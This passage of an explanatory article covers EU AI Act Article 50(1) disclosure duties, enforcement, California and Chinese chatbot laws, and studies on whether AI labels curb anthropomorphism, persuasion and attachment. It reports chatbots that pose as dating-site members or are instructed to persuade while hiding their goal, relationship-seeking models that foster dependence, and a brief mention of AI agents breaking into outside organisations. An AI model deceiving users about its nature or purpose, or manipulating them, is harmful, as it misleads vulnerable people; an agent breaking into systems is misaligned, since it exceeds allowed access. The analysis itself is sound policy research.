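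The disclosure duty clearly covers the language model, because the definition guidelines list language models among their examples of machine learning and the model exchanges messages directly with a man. The site is the provider if it built or commissioned the bot and runs it under its own name. It can't argue that the man is obviously talking to a machine, because the profile exists to keep him from recognising one. The notice is due with the first message, and a sentence in the site's terms would not replace it.

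Both bots deceive the man in the same way, but against the script he would probably have to rely on consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading actions and omissions about the main characteristics of a service, and on a dating site these surely include whether the other members exist. The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to describe the main characteristics before a customer signs up. Both directives also apply to the language model. The FTC relied on similar law in the United States.

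Consumer law even has an advantage here, since it would also cover a fake profile that an employee runs by hand. Article 50(1) applies only to AI systems, so a site that replaces its language model with a list of greetings may no longer fall under it, even though the site deceives users in the same way.

### What a notice cannot do

An AI system that complies with Article 50(1) can still be used unlawfully. The Act bans some practices, including AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and imposes further requirements on high-risk systems. For example, a companion app that properly discloses that it is an AI could still break the law by manipulating lonely users.

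Article 50(1) also does not set out which roles are suitable for a machine. The clinic could put a proper notice above its surgeon, ensure that the chatbot answers truthfully about being an AI, and comply with the article without any evidence that the chatbot's medical advice is sound. Other rules may require that evidence.

The notice also covers less than the label that ISO/IEC TR 24028 describes, which includes the system's purpose. Article 50(1) requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but not what it is trying to do, so a chatbot can introduce itself as an AI without mentioning that its task is to sell a subscription. EU consumer law fills a small part of the gap. According to the European Commission, a service's use of AI, for example in a companion app, may be an essential characteristic that the trader must disclose before the consumer enters into a contract, even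 when the use of AI is obvious.

A scam operation that builds its own chatbot may well be a provider under the Act, but criminals will ignore the duty. The article can protect victims from scammers only indirectly, when the scammers use a legitimate company's finished product and that product discloses that it is an AI when the victim asks. Victims have no such protection when scammers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

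### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks the rules in Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, while a small dating site with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

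National authorities do most of the enforcing. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the Commission's AI Office is responsible only where one company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model it runs on, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore oversee ChatGPT, while a national authority would oversee a clinic's chatbot built on another company's model. Germany's authority is the Federal Network Agency, which also handles complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that much depends on whether member states give their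 authorities enough resources.

There seems to have been no fine or public case under Article 50(1) in the first four months. Enforcement has begun with other parts of the Act. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies on 1 September about safety, security and copyright. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers a dispute concerning OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office asked both companies for information after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations.

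### California and China

California's bot law, SB 1001, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the operator intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law defines a bot as an online account whose activity is essentially not the work of a person. The scripted dating bot would meet this definition, since it doesn't matter whether the program infers anything.

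California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law requires a protocol for conversations about suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue.

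The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike interactive services in December 2025. The draft called for a notice that the user is dealing with AI, a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and measures against emotional dependence.

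## Does telling people that they are talking to a machine protect them?

A notice under Article 50(1) conveys only that the other party is an AI system. This is clearly useful to people who would otherwise have taken the system for a person. It is less clear what the notice does for people who already know, and most of the recent experiments concern them.

### Human qualities in a known machine

People readily attribute human qualities to a chatbot even when they know it is one. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes. They told participants in advance that it was a chatbot, kept the conversation to everyday subjects such as food, and instructed the model not to claim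 a body, emotions or a human identity. Afterwards, almost 68 percent of participants rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, 78 percent rated it empathetic and 75 percent rated it conscious.

The figure for consciousness probably overstates what people believed, because people may tick "conscious" on a scale that offers the word even if they had never thought of it themselves. When the researchers asked, in an open question, what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent of participants mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. They more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1 percent), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4 percent) and how fast it replied (22.5 percent).

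A notice does not remove the cues that people did mention. A chatbot replies just as quickly and fluently with a banner above it as without one.

### Is humanlike design harmful in itself?

In their second experiment, with 2,400 people in six of the countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's presentation and its sociability independently. The chatbot had either a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and uneven reply times, or a robot emoji and quick, neutral, uniform replies. It was also either warm, asking follow-up questions and adapting its style to the user, or it kept to the facts. Each participant used only one of the four resulting versions, so the researchers could measure the effect of each change alone and of both together.

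Participants rated the version with both changes about 0.4 points more humanlike than the plainest version on a five-point scale (b = 0.386). Either change alone added about 0.2 points. These increases are modest, perhaps because even the plainest version conversed fluently.

Making the chatbot more humanlike did not make people trust it more. In a game with real rewards, participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they gave the most humanlike version practically the same amount as the plainest. The researchers attribute the lack of added trust to the fact that the changes did not affect how people rated the chatbot's competence and intelligence, or their sense that it shared their goals. People did write more to the most humanlike version, and they seem to have found it better company.

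Results also varied by country, which the average does not show. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that had a human presentation without the added warmth. These findings are tentative because each version had only about 100 participants per country.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risk of humanlike design depends on how a design and a culture interact, and that such design is not harmful in itself. They think rules should vary with context instead of restricting it everywhere.

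An experiment in which people chatted about food for a few minutes can support only part of this. Participants had little reason to over-trust the chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that results might differ for medical advice or emotional support in a crisis. The experiment also compared more and less humanlike versions of one chatbot. It shows that a name and some warmth added no trust on average, but it doesn't show whether people trusted the plain version the right amount. The model dates from August 2024, so it is more than two years old and several generations behind.

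In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial long enough to detect slower effects. About 2,000 UK adults talked to Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to set its manner on a scale from cold and formal to what they call relationship-seeking, meaning that it joked, confided in the user and claimed experiences of its own.

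Participants who talked to a relationship-seeking version were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the conversations ended than those who talked to a cold one. They also leaned 14 points further towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and believed 5 points more strongly that AI systems really are conscious, although most still thought AI systems are not. A single conversation had no such effect on that belief. Attachment was strongest with moderately friendly versions, whose manner was close to that of a typical 2025 model, and weaker with excessively friendly ones.

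None of this measurably improved or worsened participants' emotional or social health. But 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that the relationship-seeking manner produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it.

Other trials had mixed results. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks and detected no significant effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. That fits the view that a humanlike manner is harmless. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported on an experiment with 12,365 French adults. Those who held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days enjoyed them, but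 ended up lonelier and ate more meals alone than the control group. The experiment compared talking to a chatbot with carrying on as normal, so it can't show that the humanlike manner caused these effects.

The claim holds up if it means that a humanlike manner does not, by itself, damage the average user's health within a month, but it goes too far if it means that such design is harmless. Kirk and colleagues' participants grew attached to a chatbot that gave them no measurable benefit, and nobody in these trials relied on the chatbot for a diagnosis.

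### What a notice does to persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a notice makes people harder to persuade. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply, 1,500 UK adults each gave their opinion on a policy, chatted with a chatbot that argued for it, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with instructions to persuade people using facts and evidence without revealing that goal. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice on the screen differed.

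| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The identity notice made no meaningful difference, though it was hard to miss. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a card stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

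An ordinary statistical test cannot show that two groups are the same, because the study may be too small to detect a difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a plausible range from about 2 points less persuasion to 2 points more, well inside those limits. The notice may still have had a slight effect, but one too small to offset much of a 13-point shift.

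The explanation is that participants already knew they were talking to a machine. When the researchers asked them whom they had talked to, 98 to 99 percent in every group said an AI chatbot, including the group that had seen no notice. Almost 30 percent of that group remembered a label that had never been there. The study therefore does not show that labels fail where people would otherwise be deceived, as in the WhatsApp experiment on romance scams.

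### Disclosing the purpose

The fuller notice gave participants new information about the chatbot: the position it would argue for, its instructions word for word, its method and its orders to hide its goal. Participants who read this looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties against it. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies in the experiment.

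This is good evidence for the advice on labelling in clause 9.11.3 of ISO/IEC TR 24028, which pairs the notice of identity with a declaration of the system's intent or purpose. However, the experiment went well beyond such a declaration. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, so they can't say which part had the effect. A brief declaration might achieve very little, since a campaign could truthfully state its chatbot's purpose as "discussing housing policy" without warning anyone.

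An operator could also misreport the purpose, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. They base this on the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor.

Halving the shift in opinion does not necessarily protect people, because opinions can shift for good reasons. Someone who changes their mind after learning an accurate fact about a policy has not been harmed, and a warning that makes them discount the fact leaves them worse informed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a related concern about governments that use chatbots to inform the public, since the disclosure damaged the reputation of whoever was behind the chatbot. The case for disclosing purpose rests at least as much on people's right to know that somebody is trying to persuade them as on any protection it gives them.

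The experiment required at least two rounds of chat, but in a real campaign people could also close the window when they read such a notice. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much the disclosure protects people. It may also overestimate the effect, since people who see the same warning every day will probably stop reading it.

### Closeness and trust under a label

Labels look more effective where people would otherwise believe they are dealing with a person. In Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues' *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), German university students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. Some of the partners' answers came from real students and some from a language model playing invented students. The researchers told half the participants that their partner was human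 and half that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers.

Participants who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it (3.72 on a nine-step scale) than those who believed it was human (4.17). They also wrote shorter answers. But their closeness still rose by about one step during the exchange, compared with 1.2 steps under the human label, so the AI label removed only a small part of the effect.

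When everybody believed that the partner was human, the model's answers to the deeply personal questions produced more closeness than the real students' answers, apparently because they disclosed more about the supposed writer's feelings and relationships. The model had invented these details, and people who were told that they were reading an AI's answers still read about a student's life.

The experiment did not involve real conversation, because the partners' answers were written in advance. The researchers also excluded people with mental health problems, who may be most at risk. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust too, but almost half of the participants gave their partner the maximum sum in the trust game, which left too little variation to analyse.

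More evidence on trust comes from people who only read what an AI wrote. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, the chatbot claimed emotions or called the user "darling", and in others it pointed out that it was an AI. When 628 Americans rated these transcripts, the disclaimers lowered both their liking for the chatbot and their willingness to rely on it for information. On average, humanlike behaviour also lowered raters' liking for the chatbot and their trust in it, and claims of a relationship with the user tended to lower both the most.

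The raters were judging other people's conversations, and a remark that annoys a bystander may not bother the person in the chat. The analysis also left out conversations in which users asked the chatbot about itself, where a disclaimer would have seemed most natural. Still, the result is consistent with research on written text. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated identical text lower when it had an AI label.

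Lower trust protects people only if they trusted too much to begin with. It would help a patient who mistakes a confident chatbot for an expert, but it would hurt someone who ignores a correct warning about two medicines as a result. None of these experiments tested whether labels made people better at telling good answers from bad ones, which is the aim of adjusting trust in the AI Act's preamble.

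### Reminders and lonely users

California and the European Commission want some chatbots to repeat the notice that they are machines, because of worries that users will become attached to them. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that such reminders may not help the lonely users who seem to need them most. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026.

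The researchers start from studies of people in relationships with chatbots, who become attached even though they know their companion isn't human. Many confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it is supposed to weaken. It could also hurt some users who draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, and a lonely user may feel lonelier with each reminder. The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

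The point about confiding has some support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who chose to share an emotional experience with an AI thought it far less judgmental than a human, even though they expected slightly better emotional support from the human. Those who chose a human saw no such difference in how judgmental the two were, so a non-human listener does not appeal to everyone.

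There is much less evidence that reminders cause distress. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, suggest that reminders may deprive users of real benefits. In their experiment, 46 people read that a companion chatbot had either a "deep mind and emotion" or no mind, then talked to it for 15 minutes. Those told it had no mind rated its capacity for a close bond 0.42 points lower on a seven-point scale. But only two participants regularly used an AI companion, and the researchers had only tentative evidence that the descriptions had registered. People's first impressions of a chatbot are also weak evidence of how a reminder would affect someone who has confided in it for a year.

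Other researchers disagree. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), reminders within the chat could help people who rely too heavily on chatbots, and some users don't know that the chatbot isn't real. The two views are partly compatible, because Laestadius's doubts concern people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. But an app can't easily tell these people from those who don't know, and a user may move from the first group to the second during a long emotional conversation. Kirk and colleagues' participants became more inclined to believe in AI consciousness over four weeks of ordinary use.

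People may also get less comfort from a chatbot than they feel they do. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study of 296 new students. Two weeks of chatting with a supportive AI "friend" reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting a random fellow student did reduce it. If that holds generally, the typical user loses little when a chat is interrupted. An interruption could still seriously harm someone in distress, and an average would not reveal that.

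Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research into when an app should send reminders and when it should hold them back, not for an end to reminders. Until someone tests this, an interval such as California's three hours is a guess. Developers could also make the companion less insistent. Over the month of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants gradually came to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the emotionally cooler ones more. They found the cooler versions just as helpful from the start.
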